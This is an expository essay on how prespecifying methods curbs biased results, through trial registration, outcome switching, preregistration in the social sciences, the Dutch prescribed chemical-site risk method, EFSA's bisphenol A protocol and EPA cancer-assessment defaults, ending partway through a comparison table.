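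A registry entry can name an outcome but leave open how it will be measured. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, give the example of "seizure rate", which researchers might later refine to the seizure rate as family members record it. The vaguer wording lets researchers decide at the end whether to use the families' counts or the clinic's.

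*Statistical principles for clinical trials* (2024), a guideline that dates from 1998, sets the rules on analysis. It comes from ICH, an international body in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Researchers must put the main features of the analysis in the protocol, including which patients it will include and how they will handle foreseeable problems such as missing data. The finer detail can wait for the statistical analysis plan, which researchers must finalise before unblinding. They must keep formal records of when they finalised the plan and when unblinding took place. Only analyses that the protocol or an amendment provided for can count as confirmatory. Regulators are unlikely to accept a claim that a drug works if it rests only on an exploratory analysis of a subgroup of patients.

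The deadline for the analysis plan is deliberately late so that, near the end of a trial, the statisticians can review the data with the treatment labels hidden. If they find that a tenth of the patients missed their last appointment, for example, they can adjust the plan without seeing whether the change favours the drug. The Dark Energy Survey team relied on the same protection when it excluded some of its galaxies.

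If the plan has no rule for extreme values, ICH says researchers should run one analysis that includes them and another that removes or reduces their effect, and then discuss the difference. Under that rule, the analyst in the invented risk model who excluded one freak event would have had to report the estimate with and without it.

Most trials look for a difference between treatments, but some aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. These are the closest medical parallel to a risk estimate, because the welcome answer is a small number. ICH does not let researchers conclude that two drugs are equivalent just because they found no significant difference, since a small or careless trial will often miss one. They have to choose a margin that they can justify clinically and show that the confidence interval stays within it. Suppose the margin is 2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients,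 and a trial finds 0.5 extra deaths with an interval from 1 fewer to 2.4 more. The drug fails the test even though the best estimate is well below the margin. Whether an analytic choice is cautious also depends on which answer people hope for. Counting patients who dropped out is the cautious choice in an ordinary trial, but ICH warns that in these trials it can make two treatments look falsely alike.

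### Why a choice of outcomes produces false positives

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up no more than 5 per cent of the time when the treatment does nothing. A trial of a useless drug with a single outcome therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Now suppose the trial has five independent outcomes and the researchers may announce whichever one turns out significant. Each has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing nothing, so

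chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 0.226

or about 23 per cent. Some of these false positives would make the drug look harmful. If the researchers want only results that favour the drug, their chance of finding one is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single outcome.

Outcomes in a real trial are usually related, as blood pressure and strokes are, which lowers the chance of a false positive. But trials also usually have more than five outcomes. The median was 27 in a set of Danish trials from the 1990s, and 27 independent outcomes would give a 75 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

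Researchers who want to keep several primary outcomes can apply a stricter test to each. With five outcomes and a threshold of 1 per cent, the overall chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. ICH wants the analysis plan to describe any such adjustment or explain why the trial doesn't need one. Readers can check the adjustment only if they know the trial had five outcomes, and they can't learn that from a paper that reports only one.

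### Who enforces registration

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the editors of several leading journals, stopped considering trials for publication unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Thousands of journals now say they follow this policy. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, also requires this of every study involving human subjects.

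In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 broadened the legal duty to register trials, which now covers most drug and device trials after the earliest phase. The law is slightly looser than the journals' rule because it lets researchers register up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. But it also requires many of them to post their results in the registry, whether or not a journal publishes them, and it provides for fines. This addresses Golub's worry about a company that runs a properly blinded trial and then withholds the results.

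Journals also endorse CONSORT, a reporting checklist for papers about randomised trials. It tells authors to define their planned outcomes completely and to declare any later changes, with reasons. Under the 2025 edition, they should also say where readers can find the protocol and the analysis plan. In Britain, the official guidance *Statistical Data Analysis* says the amended trial regulations contain no specific new requirements on statistics, but it still tells researchers to finalise the analysis plan before unblinding.

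Researchers have often ignored these rules without penalty. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that required registration. Between 2009 and mid-2013, they published 181 trials that needed it. Researchers had registered 61 of these trials late, 30 of them by a year or more, and had not registered another 21 at all. Also, 20 registry entries did not clearly specify the primary outcome and when researchers would measure it.

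### Did positive results become rarer?

If researchers used to pick their outcomes after seeing the data, positive results should have become less common once they had to register their trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

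The share of trials with positive results fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent, a drop too large to put down to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out tougher comparisons as the explanation, since about the same share of trials in each period tested the treatment against a placebo. Industry influence doesn't explain the fall either, because companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have made positive results more common.

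Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome primary, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

The comparison is weak evidence about registration, because much else changed at around the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new treatments had less to add. NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show that registration caused the drop.

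The two groups of trials also measured different things. Ten of the 17 early successes were improvements in quantities such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. The later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This difference doesn't fully explain the fall in the success rate, because among trials that counted such events, the rate still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, by a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list. But 7 of the 30 early papers never specified a primary outcome, so the earlier success rate is somewhat uncertain.

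Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, and two of them were published by the end of 2000. Registration may have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the last minute, but it can't have committed them to those outcomes before the trials began.

Null results are also normal in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 mega-trials from across medicine, of which only 33 (28 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That is well above Kaplan and Irvin's 8 per cent, but it suggests that the earlier 57 per cent is the more unusual figure.

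Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be a fairer test, but the effect of registration is hard to isolate because researchers who skip it tend to do other things worse as well. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Only 13 were registered in advance, and those trials also had more patients, longer follow-up and better accounting for patients who dropped out.

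### Outcomes that change between plan and paper

Another way to judge registration is to check whether researchers report the outcomes they planned. In outcome switching, they report a different one, for instance by demoting a disappointing primary outcome and promoting a secondary one that came out better. The first evidence of how common this was predates the journals' rule. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained the protocols of 102 published trials from two Danish ethics committees. Researchers had named a primary outcome in the protocol or the paper for 82 trials, and in 51 of these (62 per cent) they had dropped, demoted, promoted or newly introduced at least one. They acknowledged none of these changes in their papers. When asked whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49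 researchers who replied said no, although their own protocols and papers showed that they had.

The changes favoured statistical significance in 16 trials, went against it in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the remaining 21. Chan and colleagues suggest that some changes may have been innocent, because some protocols never said which outcome was primary and some researchers may have thought that "primary" meant the most interesting. So a count of changed outcomes overstates the amount of bias.

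Bias is clearer in how fully the papers reported each outcome. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results on whether the treatment worked as for non-significant ones. That would be the ratio if, for example, papers fully reported 71 per cent of significant outcomes and 50 per cent of the others. For harms the ratio was 4.7, but there were so few trials that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12. In a typical trial, the papers gave inadequate data for 65 per cent of the harms that the researchers had measured or planned to measure.

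All of these trials had written plans, but the plans did little to restrain anyone because they were kept in a committee's files, where readers could not see them.

Registries made a summary of the plan public, and researchers have since compared thousands of entries and protocols with the resulting papers. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pools 70 such comparisons, covering 6,314 studies. It estimates that the primary outcome changed in 29 to 37 per cent of studies, and secondary outcomes in 50 to 75 per cent. The comparisons vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a changed primary outcome in anything from 10 to 68 per cent of studies. Where the direction of a change was clear, it favoured significant results in 49 to 66 per cent of cases, so there may be some bias, but carelessness could explain most of the changes.

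Four of the separate comparisons give an idea of the range.

| Trials | Number checked | Primary outcome changed | Changed trials that disclosed it in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trials approved in 1994–95 | 82 | 62% | 0% |
| German university hospital trials completed in 2009–17 | 292 | 55% | 1% |
| Phase 3 cancer trials registered by February 2020 | 755 | 19% | 30% |
| COVID-19 trials | 212 | 49% | 15% |

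The Danish figures are from Chan and colleagues and the German ones from Holst and colleagues. The cancer trial figures are from Florez, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2023), *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes*, and the COVID-19 figures are from *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*. The table can't be read as a trend because each team defined a change differently. Holst and colleagues counted small changes, such as measuring an outcome after 48 hours instead of 24. If they had counted only outcomes that researchers added, dropped, promoted or demoted, their figure would have been 23 per cent. Florez and colleagues relied on changes that researchers had recorded in the registry's history, the protocol or the paper, and they found more changes in trials with more documentation. The rate was 32 per cent among trials that had published several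 versions of the protocol and 16 per cent among those that had published none.

Researchers can also edit a registry entry, which makes some changes easy to miss. In 14 per cent of the German trials, the primary outcome changed but the latest entry matched the paper, so a reader who compared only those two would not have noticed. Among all 1,746 trials in the German data, researchers made a major change to the entry for 36 after the results had been published. The registries keep the old versions, so readers can still check for such changes.

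Late changes are the most suspicious, because the researchers may already know the results. In the cancer trials, 63 of the 120 changes visible in the registry came after the trial was due to finish collecting its main data. Trials with a changed primary outcome were also more likely to be positive (61 per cent compared with 51 per cent), and the link remained after Florez and colleagues allowed for funding and for whether the trial had recruited enough patients. They caution that there can be good reasons for a change, such as slow recruitment or news from a similar trial, and that some apparent changes may be clerical errors. Changes were slightly more common in trials where everyone knew who was getting which treatment, though that difference could be due to chance.

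Findings conflict on whether switching is more common when a company has money at stake. The pooled review found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials. But Holst and colleagues found that the odds of a change within the registry were less than a third as high in trials without an industry sponsor as in trials with one. Companies may simply keep their registry entries more up to date.

Registration has not eliminated discrepancies between registered and published outcomes. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* compared final registry entries with papers for 45 trials and found different primary outcomes in 8 and different key secondary outcomes in 30. Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* that such discrepancies are still common across medicine despite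 the federal rules.

### How journals responded to corrections

Public plans should at least make it possible to correct errors. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether journals would print corrections. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed CONSORT. Whenever they found an undeclared departure from a trial's plan, they wrote to the journal. They counted any declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason.

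Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) needed a letter. This rate is much higher than the rates for primary outcomes because a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require one. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the planned secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether these discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions.

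The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 out of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven they received online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. That may often be true, but readers can't judge it for themselves unless they know that a switch took place.

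Checking each trial also took between one and seven hours. Only 29 of the 67 had a publicly available protocol from before the trial, so the team had to rely on registry entries for the rest.

Declaring a change to a study's outcomes takes much less work than finding an undeclared one. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and they disclosed and explained the additions in only a few sentences.

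### Registration without a detailed plan

Economists and psychologists took up pre-registration later than medical researchers, and mostly by choice. Unlike medicine, their fields therefore have both registered and unregistered studies from the same years. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used such studies in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* to separate the effect of registering from the effect of writing a detailed plan.

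Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. When many researchers do this, published results pile up just past the threshold for significance, much as tuned risk estimates would bunch just under an acceptance limit. The team examined all 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies. But registered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan, the economists' version of a statistical analysis plan, showed significantly less p-hacking. Many of the other registrations had no such plan or were too vague to constrain the analysis.

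The researchers chose whether to write a full plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one, so the plan's effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests. But careful researchers are presumably also more likely to register, and registration alone made no visible difference.

Pre-registration has had similarly disappointing results in psychology. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without pre-registration. They expected the pre-registered studies to report fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed. These are improvements in planning, but they are little evidence of whether pre-registration stopped researchers from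 picking results.

A registered report goes further than registration. The researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan and can ask for changes. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers check this once the results are in. The researchers may add analyses they thought of later, but must label them as such. The format therefore gives researchers less reason to want a particular answer.

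*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The main hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Part of the gap must come from the choice of subject, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies that people had reason to doubt, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. Registered reports both fix the analysis in advance and publish negative results, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the rest of the gap.

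### Who compares the plan with the report

Even a detailed plan constrains researchers only if somebody reads it, most obviously the peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper before a journal accepts it. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed authors and reviewers of clinical trials. Of the 676 who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, 34 per cent had looked at the registry. Most of those said they told the journal about any mismatch, but only a fifth advised against accepting the paper.

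Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, tested whether giving peer reviewers a trial's registration date and registered primary outcome would make published outcomes match registered ones more often. Thirteen medical journals started providing this information at different times, in random order. Among the papers the journals then published, the primary outcome matched a clear entry made before enrolment in 38 per cent of cases without the information and 40 per cent with it. After adjustment, the estimated effect was slightly negative, but the uncertainty ranged from 27 percentage points worse to 15 points better.

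This result is discouraging, but reviewers could not have prevented every failure, because a trial registered late counted as one. Nobody was required to act on the sheet, either. *Discrepancy review* describes a stronger version, in which a journal assigns one reviewer to compare the registration with the paper. Researchers have so far tested only its feasibility, so nobody knows how many discrepancies it would prevent.

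The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than is usually made for pre-registration. It works best when the plan is detailed enough to rule out alternatives and someone compares it with the report. The comparison probably also needs to have consequences. A drug regulator can refuse to treat an unplanned analysis as confirmatory, and the editor of a registered report can refuse to publish, whereas the reviewers in the experiment could only pass on what they had noticed.

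In a paper promoting pre-registration, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories had made 16 new discoveries using pre-registration, large samples and other careful practices. When the laboratories repeated the studies, the effects were on average 97 per cent as large as before. The team described their analyses as pre-registered, but critics checked the dated plans and found that these did not cover the analysis behind the headline claim, and that the project had begun with a different question. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues accepted that they had been wrong to describe the whole project as pre-registered, but disputed the journal's other concerns. Peer reviewers had missed the mistake, and the critics could demonstrate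 it only because the plans were public.

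## What happened when regulators fixed risk assessment methods in advance?

Researchers who pre-register a study write the plan themselves, but a regulator can write the plan for the people who make a risk estimate. Dutch authorities did this for accidents at chemical sites, and the European Food Safety Authority did it for a chemical in food packaging. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done it for decades for substances that may cause cancer.

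### One limit, several answers

Dutch law limits the risk to people living near sites that handle hazardous substances. The individual risk at a spot is the chance that someone who stayed there unprotected all year would die in an accident at the site. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that nobody may build houses or schools where this risk exceeds one in a million per year. Maps show this limit as a line around the site, called the risk contour. A new calculation that moves the line outwards by a few metres can make a housing plan illegal, so a lot of money depends on the method.

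In the 1990s, analysts largely chose that method themselves. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, an EU project in which seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator, and all used the same documents. One team expected a particular pipe to break about once in 2,500 years, while another expected once in 50 million years.

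Few of the causes were deep scientific disagreements. The teams had assumed different lengths for the pipe, and some had ignored that it was in use only part of the time. They took failure rates from different databases, or different numbers from the same database. When the coordinators made everyone use the same pipe length and operating hours, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for that pipe fell from 20,000 to about six.

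Shared assumptions worked less well elsewhere. In seven of the eleven accident scenarios, the highest estimate was now at most 50 times the lowest, but in the other four it was still between about 250 and 14,000 times the lowest. Estimates differed most for the arm that connects a tanker truck to the store. One team had added causes of failure for which no data existed, such as the truck moving by accident, and its guesses about these outweighed everything else in its estimate.

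Five teams produced maps that could be compared. The average distance from the site to the one-in-a-million contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the most pessimistic team would have kept houses off about four times as much land as the most optimistic one. The teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, but an acceptance limit depends on the numerical risk estimate, not the ranking.

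As with the football data, a company that wanted a low number could have got one just by choosing its analysts.

The Dutch government had published non-binding guidelines, known as the coloured books. Ale, Golbach and colleagues compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch site in *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002) and asked the participants to follow the books. Every participant departed from them somewhere, because their software required it, they found the instructions impractical, or they preferred another method on principle. The results differed by about a factor of ten, far less than in earlier exercises. Ale and colleagues doubted that this would improve much more unless the law made the books compulsory. They did not expect local authorities to notice departures, let alone object to them consistently.

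### One program and one manual

In 2006 the government chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of a commercial package. In 2008 it made the program compulsory, together with a manual from RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment.

The analyst enters the site boundary and every tank, pipe and pump into the program. For each item, the manual lists the scenarios to include and how often each one occurs. A storage tank has only three: it bursts and empties at once, it empties within ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. The program then calculates how the substance spreads in local weather and how many people it would kill, and adds up the scenarios to draw the contour. An analyst who dislikes the result can't change it the way the analyst in the invented risk model did, because the manual fixes which accidents count and which failure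 rates to use.

RIVM's manual, *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi versie 3.2* (2009), still let users change certain data. It describes a trade-off between having a single unambiguous method and being able to model particular locations.

RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the method's scope and limits, gives another reason for standardising. RIVM wanted people to argue about the method nationally, not during a local permit application. This is probably the scheme's most useful feature as a defence against motivated estimation. A company can still lobby for a lower failure rate, but the change would apply to every site in the country, including its competitors'.

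After five years, Uijt de Haag and colleagues concluded that calculations had become substantially more uniform. They worked at RIVM and were assessing their own institute's product, and they gave no figure for how much the spread had narrowed. But it is easy to believe that checking improved, because companies now submit their input files with the report and the authority can run them through the same program. Inspectors found that the files and the report sometimes disagreed, often because someone had copied a scenario wrongly.

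The scheme also made risk analysis look easier than it is. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to attend a four-day course. The Netherlands needed only about 250 calculations a year, so most users had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely. Some treated the calculation as a form to fill in and kept the default values even where the program could have modelled the site better.

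### Agreement without accuracy

If everyone uses the same wrong failure rate, they will agree on a wrong answer. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) argues that something like this happened. It was written for the Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government, and examines what happens when a tank of liquefied gas bursts at a filling station.

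Van Xanten and colleagues traced the prescribed failure rate for pressure vessels back to three studies from 1969 to 1975, which mostly concerned steam vessels. An early Dutch risk study then divided the rate by at least ten without a thorough explanation, and the manual used the reduced rate. For fixed installations, Britain assumed that this kind of explosion was 40 to 140 times more likely than the manual did. The manual also made the chance of ignition depend on how much gas escapes. Van Xanten and colleagues call this physically incorrect and quote the manual's justification, which was to stay close to earlier calculations.

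Such errors can matter a great deal near the limit. For one type of filling station, the contour lay 50 metres from the point where trucks unload. It would lie at 100 metres if the explosion were 50 per cent more likely, and at 190 metres if it were ten times as likely. Van Xanten and colleagues therefore describe the method's stability as "artificially high". The program gives everyone the same answer because its inputs are fixed, but fixing them does not remove the uncertainty.

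Some prescribed choices raise the estimate. The Dutch formula for deaths from heat was more pessimistic than the alternatives. It extended the zone where at least half of people would die to 200 metres, compared with 130 metres under a British formula and 70 under another. The method also assumes that people stand outdoors all day without even the protection of clothing. But it leaves out sabotage and no longer adds up the risks from neighbouring sites.

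The council first published its criticisms in 2010, and the government replied in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011). The government admitted that nobody had fully documented where the failure rates came from, but pointed out that the council had shown only that Dutch rates were lower than British ones, not that they were wrong, and that RIVM had doubts about the British rates too. It also cited comparisons with Britain, France and Belgium in which the safety distances were largely similar. It concluded that the method was fit for planning and needed no fundamental change.

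The government was right that a British number is not automatically correct, but similar distances are weaker evidence than it suggested, because a failure rate that is too low and a heat formula that is too pessimistic could cancel out. The old division by ten is more worrying, because a prescribed method stops later analysts from tuning the estimate but preserves any tuning by its first writers. The division may have been a sensible correction, or someone may have wanted lower numbers, and after thirty years there was no way to tell.

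Companies could use a model other than the prescribed one only if it mattered for the planning decision, validation showed that it was better for that case, they documented it so that others could reproduce the results, and they made it available to competitors. Uijt de Haag and colleagues counted two requests in five years. RIVM's experts rejected one straight away for lack of information. The other, from a natural gas plant, proposed a new model of burning gas jets that predicted a shorter flame and a smaller contour. After an extensive check against experiments, the experts found it acceptable, provided that other companies could use it too.

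### The rules since 2024

The Environment Act, which took effect in January 2024, keeps both the program and the calculation rules compulsory. RIVM says the regulations now offer no way to depart from prescribed inputs, such as failure rates, or to use other software. Where the rules offer a choice or don't cover a situation, the analyst must decide and give reasons in the report. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2022), the edition of the rules in force when the Act began, also let analysts replace a demonstrably wrong standard scenario in exceptional cases, provided they explained the change.

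Much of the remaining discretion now lies with the ministry. In 2011 the government said it would change the program and its inputs at most once every five years, to keep planning decisions stable. According to RIVM's timeline, the version prescribed in 2009 remained in force until 2020. RIVM now also publishes newer versions with, for example, better toxicity data. But the ministry does not always prescribe them immediately, because a larger contour could block building plans or put existing homes above the risk limit. RIVM advises users to consider the newest findings, even though the binding calculation may still omit them.

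Before the ministry replaced the program in 2025, consultants ran the old and new versions on 59 companies, most of them chosen because the changes were likely to affect them. The draft of the new regulation, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2024), reports the results. The contour grew for 19 companies, and one building that needs protection ended up inside it. A further 10 per cent growth in area would bring in one more. The ministry judged these consequences acceptable and went ahead.

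The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat saw the results for real sites before it settled the method, which is roughly the opposite of blind analysis. One member of the public suspected that contours for hydrogen pipelines had shrunk to suit business. The ministry replied that there had been more research on hydrogen and that RIVM checks whether changes to the software are valid. There are decent reasons to look at the results first. A method that unexpectedly condemned hundreds of homes would do real harm, and a national method can't suit every site. But if the ministry adopts improvements only when they cause little disruption, the method will drift towards low estimates even without any company's influence.

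### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical in some plastics and can linings, and small amounts of it get into food. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount people should be able to consume daily for life without appreciable harm. Average exposure was well below it, and EFSA saw no health concern. It promised to reassess BPA when new studies came out.

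This time EFSA wrote the method first. In its *Public consultation on draft Bisphenol A (BPA) hazard assessment protocol* (2017), the agency asked for comments on how it would collect data, choose studies, judge their quality and combine them. EFSA's *BPA Hazard Assessment protocol*, a presentation of the draft, lists rules for choosing studies of how BPA acts in the body. The studies had to be original research in English published since the start of 2013, and experiments on cells had to include at least one low dose. The rules excluded doctoral theses and studies of chemical mixtures.

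Lancaster University's *Workshop on bisphenol A (BPA) hazard assessment protocol* (2017) reports that the university's researchers welcomed the protocol but complained that several ad hoc methods undermined its aim of being systematic. EFSA made some of the changes they suggested and published the protocol that December. One of these critics then called publishing it before the assessment "almost unprecedented". However, EFSA's *Revised Bisphenol A (BPA) hazard assessment protocol* records that the agency tested and slightly revised the protocol before the assessment and again during it. The versions are public, so outsiders can compare them.

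EFSA published its conclusions in April 2023 as *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023). The new tolerable intake was 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than before. It rested on a study in mice, in which BPA increased the number of certain immune cells, called Th17 cells. EFSA's experts converted the critical dose to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram per day. They then divided it by 50 to allow for differences between species and between people, and for the possibility that BPA causes other effects at even lower doses:

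tolerable intake = 8.2 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.2 nanograms per kilogram per day

Average exposure in every age group was now at least a hundred times too high. The protocol did not stop EFSA from reaching this conclusion, even though it was unwelcome to the packaging industry and awkward for the agency, which had reassured the public eight years earlier.

Two other agencies still disagreed with EFSA. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) objected to how EFSA had evaluated the evidence and doubted that more Th17 cells in mice meant harm to people. It calculated its own limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's, from effects on sperm in animals. The European Medicines Agency argued that a change in immune cells is only an intermediate step, and that nobody had shown that it causes disease in animals or humans. EFSA answered that an increase in Th17 cells could lead to allergic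 lung inflammation and autoimmune disease, and that its job was to protect people before the harm was certain. The agencies could not settle the disagreement, so they published a joint account of it, as European law requires.

Rules for finding and grading studies could not settle whether a change in cell counts is a harm, and the safety factor was also partly a judgement. EFSA's 2021 draft opinion had proposed a limit of 0.04 nanograms. After public comments, the final limit was five times higher, under the same protocol. EFSA and BfR still agreed that the old limit was too high, since even BfR's was 20 times lower, and they could identify which step they disagreed about. The European Commission took the more cautious side and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food.

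### American default assumptions

In the early 1980s, many people in Washington suspected that regulators were adjusting risk assessments to fit decisions they had already made. Some wanted to move the assessments to a separate institution. Congress asked for advice, and in 1983 a National Research Council committee published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. It rejected the separate institution and recommended that agencies keep the scientific assessment distinct from the decision about what to do, and write general inference guidelines before assessing particular substances.

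An inference guideline says what to assume when the data run out. They run out often in toxicology, because researchers give large doses to a few hundred rats and regulators want to know what tiny doses do to millions of people. Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in 10 per cent of rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram per day, and that people consume 0.01 milligrams, a ten-thousandth of that dose. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores differences between rats and people.) If risk is proportional to dose, then

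risk = 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1 in 100,000

Suppose a chemical harms one in ten rats at 10,000 times the dose people receive, and the acceptance limit is a risk of one in a million. If risk is proportional to dose, the risk to people is 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it is 0.1 × 0.0001², or one in a billion, which is well below the limit. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, the risk may be zero. An assessor can't tell from the rat data which curve is right, because all three can fit it. An assessor who chose the curve separately for each chemical could therefore approve or reject almost any of them.

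The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed the advice in its 1986 guidelines on cancer. It assumed by default that a substance that causes tumours in animals can cause them in people, and that the risk is proportional to the dose. For harms other than cancer, it typically divides a dose that seems safe in animals by ten, because humans may be more sensitive, and by ten again because some humans are more sensitive than others. These defaults mostly err towards overestimating risk, as the EPA intended.

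The Red Book committee wanted the guidelines to be flexible, so that an agency could depart from them when the evidence on a particular substance justified it. The EPA did so in 1991 for some chemicals that cause kidney tumours in male rats. These chemicals act through a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and people don't, so the agency decided not to count these tumours as evidence of a danger to humans.

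In 1994 another National Research Council committee endorsed the use of defaults but criticised the EPA for lacking clear criteria for abandoning them. Its members could not agree on whether to favour caution or the most plausible science. Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines, assessors now begin with the evidence and use a default only if the evidence leaves a gap. To drop the straight-line default, they need to know enough about how the substance causes cancer to conclude that the line does not hold at low doses. A third committee, in 2009, thought this standard was still too vague and proposed replacing a default only when an alternative is clearly superior.

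Critics, many of them in industry, complain that regulators keep using defaults after the science behind them is out of date. The Red Book had already listed the "freezing" of science among the possible drawbacks of guidelines. The critics' best example is chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. In 1998 the EPA said that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a threshold, and it considered raising its health goal for drinking water from zero to 300 parts per billion. But later that year it kept the goal at zero while it consulted further. The chlorine industry sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the goal because the law required the EPA to use the best available science. The agency eventually settled on 70 parts per billion.

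Defenders of the defaults reply that without them, every assessment would become a dispute over which curve to use, and a company could delay regulation by prolonging it. A cautious default also gives companies a reason to pay for research, because only good evidence will lower the estimate. The 2009 committee added that not all outdated assumptions exaggerate the risk. When nobody has tested a chemical, agencies often leave it out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming it is harmless.

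Both complaints can be true. The chloroform case shows that an agency can accept that a default is wrong and still find it easier to keep, much as the Dutch ministry found it easier to postpone some of RIVM's improvements. The case does not show that the EPA should have had no default. Delay kept the American estimate high, but it can keep the Dutch one low.

### Who could change the method

| | Dutch chemical sites | Bisphenol A | US cancer assessments |
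|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the method | RIVM, with industry, consultants and other authorities; the ministry makes it binding | EFSA, after public comment | EPA, on the National Research Council's advice |
| Who makes the estimate | The company or its consultant | EFSA | Usually EPA |
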